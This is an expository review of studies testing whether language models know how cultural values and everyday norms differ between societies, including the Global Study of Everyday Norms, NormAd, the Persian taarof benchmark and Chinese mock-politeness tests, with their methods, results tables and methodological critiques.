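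A random seed sets the chance element in a model's choice of words. The ratio exceeded 1 in 49 of 117 cases (42%) and reached as high as 5.56. GPT-4o failed on six of the ten questions and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on one, although Claude's random variation counted as zero because the researchers could not vary its seed. Changing the tone from neutral to friendly or combative moved Mistral-7B by as much as 2.41 units on the cultural map, which is comparable to the distance between countries.

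These figures describe the noise in a single answer. If the errors are independent, averaging 30 answers makes the error about 5.5 times smaller, which would bring even the worst ratio down to about 1. The ratio's denominator is the spread between models, so if all models agreed on a question, the ratio would be high even if each model was very consistent. The spread between countries would be a better denominator for claims about culture.

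Despite the changes in wording, all ten models that answered enough questions to be placed on the map were in the half associated with self-expression values, as in earlier studies. The other two refused too often to be placed. Llama-3.1-8B declined the questions about abortion and homosexuality in all 30 versions, so averaging across versions could not fill in the missing answers.

Averaging also misses situations that the researcher leaves out. Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, had five models choose between countries on questions such as which has the more interesting culture or is more democratic. The models answered without context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. Rewording the question significantly changed Llama-3.3-70B's choices in 10% of comparisons, while changing the writing task did so in 37%.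 All five models ranked Global South countries higher in the video script and lower without context.

Trhlik and colleagues also repeated the tests of how models trade one outcome against another. The overall order of 50 outcomes hardly changed between contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96, but for the median pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate was 2.47 times the lowest. Averaging over wordings may give a stable answer that applies only to questions without context, which users seldom ask. Context matters less for a study that needs only a rough ordering than for one that reports precise values.

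### Asking what people would say

Another reply is to ask the model about people rather than about itself. For example, a researcher can ask how important people in Turkey would say religion is in their lives. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* partly does this by rewording Hofstede's "Do you feel" as "Does the average person feel". The question then has a correct answer, which the survey supplies, and "no preference" is no longer a reasonable answer.

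Asking a model to estimate what members of a culture say makes steerability unnecessary, because the model does not have to adopt the culture itself. It doesn't make answers extrapolable from one issue to another, but researchers no longer need to assume that they are if they ask about each issue they care about. Stability remains a problem, since a model that tends to answer 2 will also do so in its estimates. These studies therefore need to vary the format, as *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) does by repeating its questions in several languages.

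The test now measures knowledge, so a model could predict Turkish and Swedish answers perfectly and still talk to every user as a Swede would. That limitation is acceptable for testing whether models have learned cultural differences, but Khan and colleagues are still right that the test cannot show which culture a model has.

### Fixing the method in advance

Khan and colleagues recommend preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypotheses and methods before they collect any data. The four variations in the cover-letter test can be combined in 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 36 ways. A researcher who tried them all and reported only the most striking result could mislead readers about a model, even with real data. Nguyen and Ahmad similarly advise choosing the system prompt in advance and reporting results for at least one alternative.

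Preregistration does not justify any of the three assumptions. It stops researchers from choosing a format because of its result, but the format they commit to is still one of 36, and the others may give different answers. Preregistration is most useful when researchers average over several formats, because they must choose the set before anyone knows which formats will favour which country.

Even stable answers may have little to do with what a model does. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) elicited preferences from seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2, over outcomes such as saving the lives of people of different nationalities. The preferences were consistent enough to predict 94% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund an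 outcome if the work won. When the model ranked that outcome highly, judges who did not know the condition preferred its work in 51.2% of decided cases, which is indistinguishable from chance. Telling the models to try hard raised the figure to 76.8%.

Cultural values are unlikely to show in the quality of an essay, and a preference that does not make a model work harder could still affect the advice it gives or how bluntly it disagrees. The experiment does show, however, that consistent answers are not enough to predict behaviour, even when they pass every test of stability.

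## Whether models know how everyday norms differ between societies

Most tests that ask a model to predict people's survey answers are about values rather than everyday behaviour. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026), however, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling asked four chatbots how acceptable people in 90 societies find behaviours such as kissing at a party or arguing on a bus. The differences the chatbots estimated between societies were less than half as large as those in the survey, and for many scenarios the chatbots were poor at identifying which societies were stricter.

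Several of the behaviours are forms of talking, so the study is closer to conversational norms than a survey of values is. But it covers only whether people may argue on a bus, not how they should word a disagreement.

### A survey of 15 behaviours in 10 situations

The human data come from the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2025) present in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*. The study combined 15 behaviours, such as talking, bargaining, cursing, flirting and reading a newspaper, with 10 situations, such as a funeral, a library, a job interview and a party, to make 150 scenarios. Between July 2023 and May 2024, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated the behaviours in these situations from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate). A society's norm for each scenario is the average rating,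 typically from about 54 people. A few ratings are missing because local ethics rules excluded kissing from the survey in Saudi Arabia and both kissing and flirting in Kuwait.

The samples are not representative, since on average 70% of a society's respondents were students. But respondents also answered three sets of questions about values and religion that appear in representative surveys, and societies' average answers in the samples and those surveys correlated at 0.73 to 0.85. The samples therefore reflect real differences between societies reasonably well on those topics, but the answers about everyday norms can't be checked this way because no representative survey of those norms exists.

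The four chatbots were GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The researchers asked them to imagine people from a named society rating a scenario and to estimate the average rating, with up to two decimals. They asked five times for each combination of society and scenario and averaged the answers. After seeing the main results in GPT-5, they preregistered two of them as predictions before testing the other three models. Both predictions held for all three.

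### The size of the differences and their pattern

A model can go wrong about cultural differences in two separate ways, and the study has a measure for each. Both apply to one scenario at a time. The compression ratio concerns size:

compression ratio = (standard deviation of the model's estimates across societies) / (standard deviation of the survey averages across societies)

A ratio below 1 means the model understates the differences between societies. The cross-cultural correlation, which Rigouts Terryn and Bulté also used, is high when the model rates the behaviour as more acceptable in the societies where people rate it as more acceptable.

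Here are invented ratings of arguing in a restaurant, with two imaginary models.

| | Survey | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Society A | −1.0 | −0.2 | 0.0 |
| Society B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Society C | 1.0 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Compression ratio | | 0.2 | 1.0 |
| Cross-cultural correlation | | 1.0 | −0.5 |

Model 1 gets the pattern of differences between the three societies exactly right, but it wrongly suggests that arguing is a minor matter in all of them. Model 2 gets the size of the differences right but misidentifies where arguing is more acceptable.

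The next table shows the real results, averaged over the 150 scenarios. The last column is a profile correlation, computed across the scenarios within each society and then averaged over societies.

| Model | Compression ratio | Cross-cultural correlation | Correlation within a society |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 0.86 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.83 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 0.83 |
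| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 0.87 |

Random error in the survey explains little of this. Correcting for it raises the ratios to between 0.47 and 0.54. Correcting for variation in the models' own answers as well raises the cross-cultural correlations to between 0.26 and 0.40. The models also exaggerate the differences between situations. Within a society, their answers were spread 1.3 to 1.6 times as widely across scenarios as people's were, so a tendency to avoid extreme numbers does not explain why they understate the differences between societies.

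The low correlations are a more serious failing than the narrow spread. A forecaster who is unsure how societies differ makes smaller errors by keeping the estimates close together. With a correlation of 0.27, squared error is lowest when the spread of the estimates is 0.27 times the surveyed spread, so GPT-5's 0.49 is already wider than the correlation justifies. For a scenario with exactly these two values, ignoring errors in the overall level, GPT-5's squared error would be only about 2% smaller than if it had given every society the same rating. Widening its estimates to match the surveyed spread would make them look more realistic but increase the squared error by about half.

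### Kissing and talking

Not every scenario is like that. The table shows GPT-5's cross-cultural correlation for eight of the behaviours, averaged over the ten situations. The last column comes from another survey question, which asked what someone who disapproved of the behaviour would consider its main problem. It gives the number who chose "vulgar" as a share of those who chose "vulgar", "inconsiderate" or "lacking sense".

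| Behaviour | Cross-cultural correlation | Share answering "vulgar" |
|---|---|---|
| Kissing on the mouth | 0.62 | 55% |
| Flirting | 0.58 | 46% |
| Cursing | 0.42 | 46% |
| Arguing | 0.16 | 15% |
| Using a mobile phone | 0.12 | 8% |
| Bargaining | 0.12 | 13% |
| Reading a newspaper | 0.11 | 8% |
| Talking | 0.07 | 13% |

The other models ranked the behaviours in much the same order. Across all 150 scenarios, accuracy rose with vulgarity even after the researchers controlled for how much societies differ on each scenario, with partial correlations of 0.48 to 0.54. Concerns about inconsiderateness or lack of sense showed no such link. For GPT-5, the link with vulgarity also held when the researchers removed any single behaviour, including kissing. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling treat their interpretation as provisional because the study covered only 15 behaviours.

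They suggest that people write more openly about cultural differences in vulgarity, so models have more text to learn from. Travel advice often warns against kissing in public, but seldom discusses whether to read a newspaper at work. Vulgar behaviour may also be easier to predict from general knowledge. The 2025 survey found that societies which put care, fairness and liberty ahead of loyalty, authority and purity are more permissive about it. Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues (2026), in *Same flavours, different taste buds*, report that a model based on the types of moral concern a behaviour evokes, and on how sensitive each society is to them, predicts 76% of the variation in norms for 19 morally contentious behaviours in 42 societies. A chatbot that has learned roughly which societies are traditional could therefore predict how permissive they are about public kissing without having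 learned anything about kissing there.

For dialogue systems the order of the table is discouraging, because talking, arguing and bargaining are all near the bottom.

### Whether a different prompt would help

The main prompts were in English, but respondents had answered in their own languages, so the researchers repeated 30 scenarios in the local languages of 16 societies.

| Model | Ratio, English | Ratio, local language | Correlation, English | Correlation, local language |
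|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.24 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.41 | 0.72 | 0.15 | 0.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.41 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Prompting in the local language improved both correlation and spread for every model, whereas Rigouts Terryn and Bulté had found that it worsened the match on values when the prompt named the country. But part of the gain in spread does not reflect better knowledge of norms. Claude's estimates moved twice as far apart, while its correlation rose by only 0.04. If a model gives higher numbers in Turkish than in German for any society, its estimates for Turkey and Germany will move apart for reasons unrelated to their norms.

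The researchers asked about Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey in all four countries' languages. They compared prompts in each country's own language with prompts in English, measuring how closely the differences between countries in the models' answers matched those in the surveys. Own-language prompts improved the match in two of the four models, but no change was larger than about one standard error, so the improvements could be due to chance.

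Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a cleaner test because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. A model can't use the language of an Arabic prompt to tell the two apart, so it must have learned how they differ. None of the four models had. They scored between −0.02 and 0.10 in English and between −0.19 and 0.06 in Arabic, on a measure where 1 means that a model fully recovers the surveyed difference and 0 means that it recovers none.

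Khan and colleagues had warned that a model's answers can depend on the form of the question, but other forms gave similar results here. The researchers tried asking directly how appropriate the behaviour is in the society, without mentioning survey respondents, and tried a scale from 0 to 100. Across models and prompts, the ratio stayed between 0.39 and 0.55 and the correlation between 0.21 and 0.33. The link with vulgarity stayed positive in all 12 combinations, but these tests covered only 30 scenarios, and the margin of error included zero in nine of the 12.

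The models described whole populations while the survey mostly reached students, but this mismatch appears to have made little difference. In the 54 societies with enough students, the students' averages correlated at 0.98 with those of the full sample, so looking only at students hardly changed how societies compared. Asking GPT-5 specifically about university students raised its correlation with the students' ratings only from 0.28 to 0.30.

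These checks make it unlikely that one unlucky choice of prompt produced the result, but the cause is still unclear. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling say they cannot tell whether the models have little information about particular societies, the prompts fail to draw that information out, or the models convert it badly into numbers.

### What the models assume when no society is named

The researchers also asked the models for ratings without naming a society, then compared each model's answers with its estimates for the 90 named societies. The closest match was the United States for GPT-5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini, and Australia for Claude, with the United States a very close second. The United States was not a typical country in the models' estimates, so typicality does not explain the match. When the researchers ranked each model's 90 profiles by closeness to the average of the others, the United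 States came between 40th and 81st.

When the models' default answers were compared with the surveyed norms of all 90 societies, however, the United States was not the closest match. Between 3 and 23 other societies were closer, depending on the model. This fits the results on values, where GPT-4o's default answers were closest to Finland's. The default is American in the sense that it reflects the model's assumptions about Americans, but it matches their actual norms less well, so an American user could still find its advice on manners slightly unfamiliar.

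### Lower accuracy in less developed societies

The researchers also measured each model's average error for each society across the 150 scenarios, after correcting for any tendency to rate everything there too high or too low. Errors were generally smaller in societies that scored higher on the United Nations' Human Development Index, with correlations between −0.52 and −0.77. Depending on the model, the error averaged 0.59 to 0.70 points in the West and 0.78 to 0.97 in Africa.

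Part of the gap in accuracy between rich and less developed societies arises because the models generally spread their ratings too widely, though training on more text about rich countries may also contribute. Suppose a model rates one scenario at 2 and another at −2 for each of two societies. If people's average ratings in the first society are 1.5 and −1.5, each estimate is off by 0.5. If the averages in the second are 0.8 and −0.8, each estimate is off by 1.2, even though the model correctly identifies which behaviour is acceptable in both societies. Errors are therefore larger where people's averages lie close together, which is more common in less developed societies. Norms in those societies also tend to be further from the world average, which makes them harder to estimate for a model that makes societies too similar.

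When the researchers adjusted for these two properties, most of the link with development disappeared, and for GPT-5.4 and Claude no significant link remained. The adjustment is imprecise because development and the spread of ratings correlate at 0.71, but another result supports it. The researchers measured how much of each society's departure from the average norms a model reproduced, with 1 meaning all of it. The models scored 0.26 to 0.44 in Asia, 0.18 to 0.33 in Africa and 0.18 to 0.29 in the West. The West should have scored highest if the models knew Western societies best.

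Averages lie closer together in some societies, possibly because people there distinguish less between situations. If so, the models fail to capture a fact about those societies' norms, and the adjustment hides that failure. Careless answers could also be the cause, because random ratings pull every average towards the middle, and the share of respondents who passed the survey's attention check varied greatly between societies. In that case, the adjustment corrects a fault in the data.

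### Why models do so well on American norms

The same research group had earlier reported a seemingly opposite result. In *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*, Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) used ratings from 555 Americans, who had each rated 50 of 555 scenarios, such as crying on a bus or laughing at a job interview, from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average ratings than any participant's own ratings were. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each came closer than at least 98% of participants, or at least 96% when the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, the only answers participants could give.

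Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the people and the models had different tasks. Participants said how appropriate they found a behaviour, while the models estimated the average, so a person with an unusual opinion counted as inaccurate. In a follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues removed most of this advantage for the models by collecting estimates of the American averages from 320 people. Six models still clearly beat the average person. Averaging several models helped little because they made similar mistakes, while averaging people's estimates helped a great deal because their mistakes differed. Combining people with models worked best.

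In one shared mistake, GPT-4.5, Claude and Gemini rated reading in church too low. Americans gave it 6.4 on average, but GPT-4.5 gave it 2.7. The participants probably had hymns and scripture in mind, while the models were probably rating someone reading a novel.

A model can estimate one country's norms well but still give poor estimates of how countries differ, because most everyday norms are widely shared. People nearly everywhere consider it more acceptable to eat in a restaurant than to shout at a funeral, so a model that gave every society the same ratings would still rank the scenarios well within each one. The correlations within societies can therefore exceed 0.8 while the cross-cultural ones stay near 0.3.

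The models' advantage over individuals is also smaller outside the American study. In the 90-society data, the models came closer to a society's norms than an average of 46% to 82% of its own respondents did, depending on the model. Every model's figure varied widely between societies, with GPT-5's ranging from 5% to 94%. The scenarios differed from those in the American study, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

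### Etiquette from 75 countries

Researchers can test this knowledge with surveys of degrees of acceptability or with questions about definite rules. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024), in *NormAd*, used GPT-4 to turn etiquette from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian website that explains customs around the world, into 2,633 short stories about eating, visiting, giving gifts and basic manners in 75 countries. In one story, set in Egypt, Michael empties his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. According to the Cultural Atlas, guests in Egypt should leave a little food, so the right answer is that his behaviour is unacceptable. For other stories, the right answer is "acceptable" or "neutral".

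The models received the country's name, the name plus a general value such as appreciation of the host's effort, or the rule itself. With only the name, the best models at the time, GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4 and Mistral-7B, were right in 51% to 56% of cases, compared with about 33% for guessing. Adding the value raised this to between 59% and 63%. Given the rule, GPT-4 reached 88%, compared with 96% for two human judges. The leading models did better on English-speaking countries than on African and Islamic ones, and were generally weakest on gift-giving, where the rules can cover the number and colour of gifts.

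These models are now obsolete, but newer ones seem to have improved little on the main score. Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, tested two newer models on a corrected version of the stories. Given only the country's name, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 56% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 65%.

The main reason is the neutral stories, which make up 30% of the total. The software created each one by pairing a story with a rule from a different cultural region, so "neutral" means that the rule is irrelevant to the story. But when the prompt gives only a country, it leaves out the rule, so the model has no basis for judging the rule irrelevant. Gemini identified none of the neutral stories, so its score could not exceed 70%. Singh and colleagues also tested the models on only the other stories, with "acceptable" and "unacceptable" as the only choices. Gemini was then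 right about 94% of the time and GPT-5.6 about 78%, averaged over the acceptable and unacceptable stories.

This is much better than the 90-society results suggest, but it may not reflect knowledge of how countries differ. Many rules in the Cultural Atlas hold in many places, and a model can often recognise rudeness without knowing where it happened. According to *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs* (2025), GPT-5's score on the original three-way question fell from 59% to 54% when the prompt included the country. A stricter test would set the same story in two countries whose rules conflict, so a model would have to change its answer to be right both times.

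The two kinds of test may also draw on different knowledge. The Cultural Atlas describes customs that someone thought worth explaining to outsiders, and models have probably been trained on it or similar guides. But hardly anyone writes down how acceptable it is to talk on a bus in Poland compared with Peru.

### Newer models and open-ended answers

Every model tested in the 90-society study now has a newer version. The researchers used some newer models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6, to help prepare the paper but did not test them. The results also show no trend from older to newer models. GPT-5.4 had a slightly lower ratio and correlation than the older GPT-5, but unlike GPT-5, it did not reason before answering.

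*CultureForest* (2026) tests some models of the same generation on 5,378 questions, also based on the Cultural Atlas, about customs in 53 countries and regions. Each question involves three norms, and the right answer must respect all of them. On multiple choice, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored between 92% and 96%. When they had to judge each of the four options separately and get all four right, they scored between 51% and 53%. These lower scores are compatible with fairly high accuracy on each option, since a model that judged each one correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others, would get all four right about 52% of the time.

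The models also had to answer without being given options. A second model scored whether the answers respected the norms, on a scale from −100 to 100, and the models averaged 51 to 57. The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring country or region was 76 to 83 points, compared with 15 to 29 on multiple choice. Choosing the politest of four options evidently requires less knowledge of a country than deciding what to do there.

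*LoSoNA* (2026) tests the most recent models in conversation, but on the norms of individual chat groups rather than those of different societies. With ordinary prompts, Claude Fable 5 scored 47% and most of the other seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored below 37%. A prompt that drew attention to norms raised Claude Fable 5's score to 82%, barely changed GPT-5.5's and lowered Mistral Medium 3.1's. The exact figures are unreliable because the test had only 38 scenarios, but Claude Fable 5's large gain suggests that a model may be able to follow a group's norms but not do so unless told to look for them.

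## Persian ritual politeness as a test of chatbots

A chatbot that picks the right custom from a list may still break that custom when someone makes it an offer. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr et al., 2025) tests this with taarof, the Iranian system of ritual politeness. The study gives a model a role in an Iranian conversation and checks its reply, so the results concern ways of talking rather than values.

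### How taarof works

A taxi driver in Iran may decline a passenger's fare by saying "Be my guest this time." He means the offer as a courtesy and expects the passenger to insist on paying, but many foreigners would thank him and get out. Hosts and guests do much the same with food, and they may repeat the offer and refusal about three times before either can tell whether the other is sincere.

Encyclopaedia Iranica describes taarof as both a way of speaking that lowers the speaker and raises the other person, and a set of courteous gestures. One routine goodbye literally presents the speaker as a sacrifice for the other person. Letting someone else go through a door first and playing down a compliment are also taarof. Some people do it so well that it sounds sincere, while others use it to flatter or deceive.

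The study's scenarios involve starting the ritual (43.9% of cases), recognizing it (25.5%) or returning it (30.6%). Someone whose friend admires a belonging may start the ritual by offering the item as a gift. A neighbour who has come to borrow eggs and hears "Come in, don't just stand at the door" should recognize the invitation as a polite formula and decline at first. The taxi passenger returns the driver's courtesy by insisting on paying.

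### How the test works

Gohari Sadr and colleagues collected 30 types of taarof from 15 academic and cultural sources, including the Cultural Atlas, and wrote role-play scenarios based on them. Each scenario gives the place, the two roles, some background and the user's opening line. It also includes a description of a proper reply, which the model does not see. The reply should include taarof in 70% of the scenarios, while in the rest taarof would be out of place. For example, when an employee offers the CEO a traditional tea from the employee's own culture, refusing it could seem disrespectful.

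GPT-4 then wrote two variants of each scenario, and five native speakers reviewed them all. The main text mentions 100 original scenarios and the appendix 150, but only 150 fits the total of 450. The variants keep the same expected behaviour as the original. In one, a restaurant bill becomes a bag of popcorn at the cinema, but the model still has to insist on paying. A model that gets the original wrong will probably get the variants wrong too, so the test has only about 150 independent situations.

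GPT-4 also marked the replies, answering yes or no to whether each one met the description of the proper reply. It agreed with the researchers on 94% of the 50 replies they marked by hand, but with so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 84% to 98%. The check covers only GPT-4's ability to compare a reply with a description. If the description is too strict, a reply that many Iranians would find polite still counts as wrong.

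### Results for models and people

The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 trained further on Persian text. For comparison, 33 people answered 30 of the scenarios. Eleven were native speakers of Persian, 11 were heritage speakers, who typically learn a language from their family while living in another country, and 11 were not Iranian.

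| | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

Where taarof was expected, the models did at best about as well as the non-Iranians and roughly half as well as native speakers. The human groups are so small that one unusual participant can move a group's average by up to nine points. But the gaps between the groups are about twice that size, and the groups rank in the order we would expect from their familiarity with Iran.

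The models' high scores in the last column do not show that they can tell when taarof is unwelcome, because a chatbot that always spoke plainly would also do very well there, while failing nearly everywhere else. A chatbot that always performed taarof could score about 70% overall, more than any of the five models.

Native speakers also departed from the expected behaviour in nearly one case in five. Some of these departures may be good Persian manners. The descriptions of expected behaviour come largely from scholarly work and etiquette guides, but in practice Iranians use less taarof the closer they are to someone, and 55% of the scenarios are casual. Other departures look like ordinary disagreement, since native speakers agreed with one another only 88% of the time.

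The models did best on gifts and worst on requests and compliments. Gohari Sadr and colleagues suggest that gifts are easier because Chinese, Japanese and Arab etiquette also call for refusing a gift at first, which gives models more examples to learn from. The non-Iranian participants sometimes misread the etiquette badly. In one scenario, a guest has already declined chocolate several times, and the host says she won't take no for an answer. The guest should now accept a piece out of respect, even without intending to eat it, but one participant answered, "Excuse me? I said no!"

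The models may have given some correct replies for the wrong reasons. The researchers wrote 110 pairs of scenarios that differed only in gender. GPT-4o met taarof expectations in 43.6% of cases when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man, and Claude did so in 46.4% and 32.7%. When a female colleague offered GPT-4o some of her lunch, it declined on the grounds that men and women should not share food in Iran. Taarof does call for an initial refusal here, but for a different reason, and the prompt had not identified the model as a man.

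### A polite reply that fails

Llama 3 received a similar offer from a male colleague: "Would you like to try some of my lunch?" It replied, "Thank you so much for offering, I'd love to try some," and asked what he had. In an English-speaking office, this would be a friendly answer. Polite Guard, an Intel classifier that sorts text into four levels of politeness, labelled the reply polite. But in Iran the colleague may have offered only because it would be rude to eat in front of someone without offering. Llama 3 should have refused at first, so that he could either drop the matter or offer again to show he meant it. The reply's wording is fine, but accepting was a mistake that more thanks would not have fixed.

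Polite Guard classified 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as "polite" or "somewhat polite", but only 41.7% of all the replies met the Persian expectation. At least 42.8% of the replies were therefore polite by the general standard but wrong by the Persian one. A developer who relied on such a classifier would wrongly conclude that the chatbot was polite enough for use in Iran.

### Prompts in Persian

When the researchers translated the scenarios into Persian, DeepSeek V3's score on those where taarof was expected rose from 36.6% to 68.6%. GPT-4o gained 33.1 points, Claude 25.2, Llama 3 12.8 and Dorna 11.0. Prompting in the local language had much smaller and less consistent effects in the tests of values and everyday norms. One possible reason is that taarof relies on set phrases, which appear in Persian training text alongside the situations that call for them. Opinions about abortion or politics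 are less closely tied to particular words.

Naming the country made less difference. Without the words "in Iran", GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek scored about the same in English, while Llama 3 lost 11.7 points and Dorna 4.5. If mentioning Iran hardly affects a model's score, its successes in English probably come mostly from manners common in many places, such as being modest about a compliment.

Training on Persian text does not reliably teach Persian norms either. *Unmasking the Factual-Conceptual Gap in Persian Language Models* (Sakhaeirad, Ma'manpoosh and Hemmat, 2026) tested seven small open models on 81 Persian customs and superstitions, including taarof. For each one, the models judged a situation in which people follow the custom and another in which they break it. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 63% of the correct situations and rejected 73% of the violations. Dorna2, a version of Llama 3.1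 8B further trained on Persian, accepted 91% of the correct situations but rejected only 30% of the violations.

Sakhaeirad and colleagues conclude that the Persian training badly damaged the model's judgement, but much of the change is that the model says yes more often. Averaging the two figures gives 68% for Llama 3.1 and 60.5% for Dorna2, compared with 50% for guessing. The Persian training made the model worse at telling the situations apart, but by much less than the 43-point drop in rejected violations suggests.

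Larger and newer models also have difficulty with Iranian norms when the questions are in Persian. *TARAZ* (Iranmanesh, Davoudi et al., 2026) tested 15 models on 535 short questions about social norms, and GPT-5 judged whether each answer matched the accepted one. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 each got about 42% right, and DeepSeek V3 got 44%. On questions about everyday life in Iran, GPT-5 scored 72% and Claude 82%. This comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty of norms, because each norm question had only one accepted answer, while the questions about everyday life had 3.7 on average.

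### Training a model in taarof

Gohari Sadr and colleagues also trained Llama 3 8B on 345 scenarios and tested it on the other 105, keeping each original scenario and its variants in the same set. Supervised fine-tuning trained the model on examples of proper replies. Direct preference optimization trained it on pairs of proper and improper replies to the same scenario, to make the proper reply more likely relative to the improper one.

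| Llama 3 8B on the test scenarios | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.2% | 63.0% | 43.8% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 59.0% | 77.8% | 63.8% |
| Direct preference optimization | 79.5% | 70.4% | 77.1% |

The improvements of 21.8% and 42.3% in the paper's abstract are percentage-point gains, and they apply only to scenarios where taarof was expected. In those scenarios, the score rose from 37.2% to 59.0% with supervised fine-tuning and to 79.5% with direct preference optimization, relative increases of 59% and 114%. Scores also rose where taarof was out of place, so the model had not simply learned to refuse everything. Putting 12 examples in the prompt, without any training, raised the score to 57.6% where taarof was expected, almost as high as supervised fine-tuning did.

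The model's score of 79.5% is close to the native speakers' 81.8%, but it is based on little data. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 78 scenarios that call for taarof and 27 that do not, which correspond to only about 26 and nine original situations. The model also scored higher on these unseen scenarios than on the ones used for training (68.4%), so the test scenarios may have been easier for it.

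A further problem is that GPT-4 wrote some of the training replies, labelled others and then marked the test. The trained model may have learned partly to write replies that GPT-4 scores highly, and Iranian judges might have scored them lower.

The trained models still missed some of the subtler expectations. In one scenario, a boss proposes a sushi dinner to an employee who is allergic to seafood. The model trained by supervised fine-tuning welcomed the idea and said it would choose a sushi restaurant without seafood. According to the test, the proper reply would not mention the allergy at first. It is debatable whether a chatbot should learn to give such advice, even if the test describes the custom accurately.

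### Whether the figures still apply

The five models in the taarof study all date from 2024, and no one appears to have published results on the same test for models released in 2026. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey from October, still relies on the original figures. According to the survey, models with memory and more information about their users should adapt better to those users' norms, but there is little evidence on this so far. Current chatbots may well score higher than the 34% to 42% in the study.

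*Progressing beyond Art Masterpieces or Touristic Clichés* (2026) raises a different objection, that a single politeness ritual is too narrow a basis for judging a model's cultural alignment. That is fair if the aim is to measure knowledge of Persian culture as a whole, but the narrow focus is useful for studying conversational norms because a native speaker can say fairly definitely what a proper reply would do. A more serious limit is that the test ends after one reply, so a model can pass by refusing tea once, without showing that it would accept the third offer.

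### Chinese mock politeness

Taarof involves saying polite things one may not mean to be courteous, whereas mock politeness uses polite words to insult someone. In *The Mask of Civility*, Zhang, Xiang and Liu (2026) tested whether models can recognize mock politeness in Chinese. They collected 100 dialogues, 60 from sources such as television dramas and interviews and 40 written by a language model. In one of the invented dialogues, a man arrives late at a barbecue restaurant and blames the traffic. A friend replies that the restaurant should feel honoured that such a busy man has come.

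Six models, including GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek V3.2, labelled each dialogue as polite, impolite or mock polite. With a plain prompt, they were right 72% to 86% of the time, and 81% on average. Adding one example of each category left the average at 81%, adding definitions raised it to 83%, and adding both raised it to 86%. The best result was 91%, for ByteDance's Doubao with definitions, and the worst was 70%, for GPT-5.1 with examples. A score of 85% on 100 dialogues has a margin of error of about seven points, so many of these differences could be due to chance.

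Zhang and colleagues conclude that Chinese models generally do better than American ones, but they tested only one American model, and with the plain prompt GPT-5.1 beat both Alibaba models. Some of the labels are also open to dispute. In one interview, an actor says he hopes to make a film, and the host asks whether he would mind playing someone ugly. He laughs and says he wouldn't. The exchange is labeled mock politeness, but it could just as well be friendly teasing.

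*Honeyed Words, Hidden Daggers* (Kang, Gong et al., 2026) tested current models on a much larger dataset. Its 1,592 items come from *Empresses in the Palace*, a Chinese drama about rivalry between an emperor's consorts, and the reference answers come from 47 hours of expert commentary on the show. In one scene, a consort congratulates a rival on becoming pregnant so quickly. Everyone knows the emperor has hardly visited her, so the remark implies that the child may not be his. The Empress understands the insult, but another consort takes it as sincere praise.

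The models answered multiple-choice questions about what the speaker really meant and what a particular listener privately concluded. They also described each listener's reaction in their own words, and another model scored these descriptions. In addition, they classified remarks as politeness, mock politeness or open rudeness. The table gives the results as percentages for five of the 34 models on the 791 public items.

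| Model | Speaker's intent | Listener's conclusion | Listeners' reactions | Type of politeness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.2 | 79.6 | 58.4 | 89.6 | 73.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74.5 | 78.8 | 53.3 | 89.6 | 72.3 |
| Kimi K3 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 53.4 | 77.4 | 66.8 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 51.7 | 49.5 | 59.4 | 52.3 |
| GPT-4o | 51.0 | 50.4 | 39.0 | 63.2 | 49.3 |

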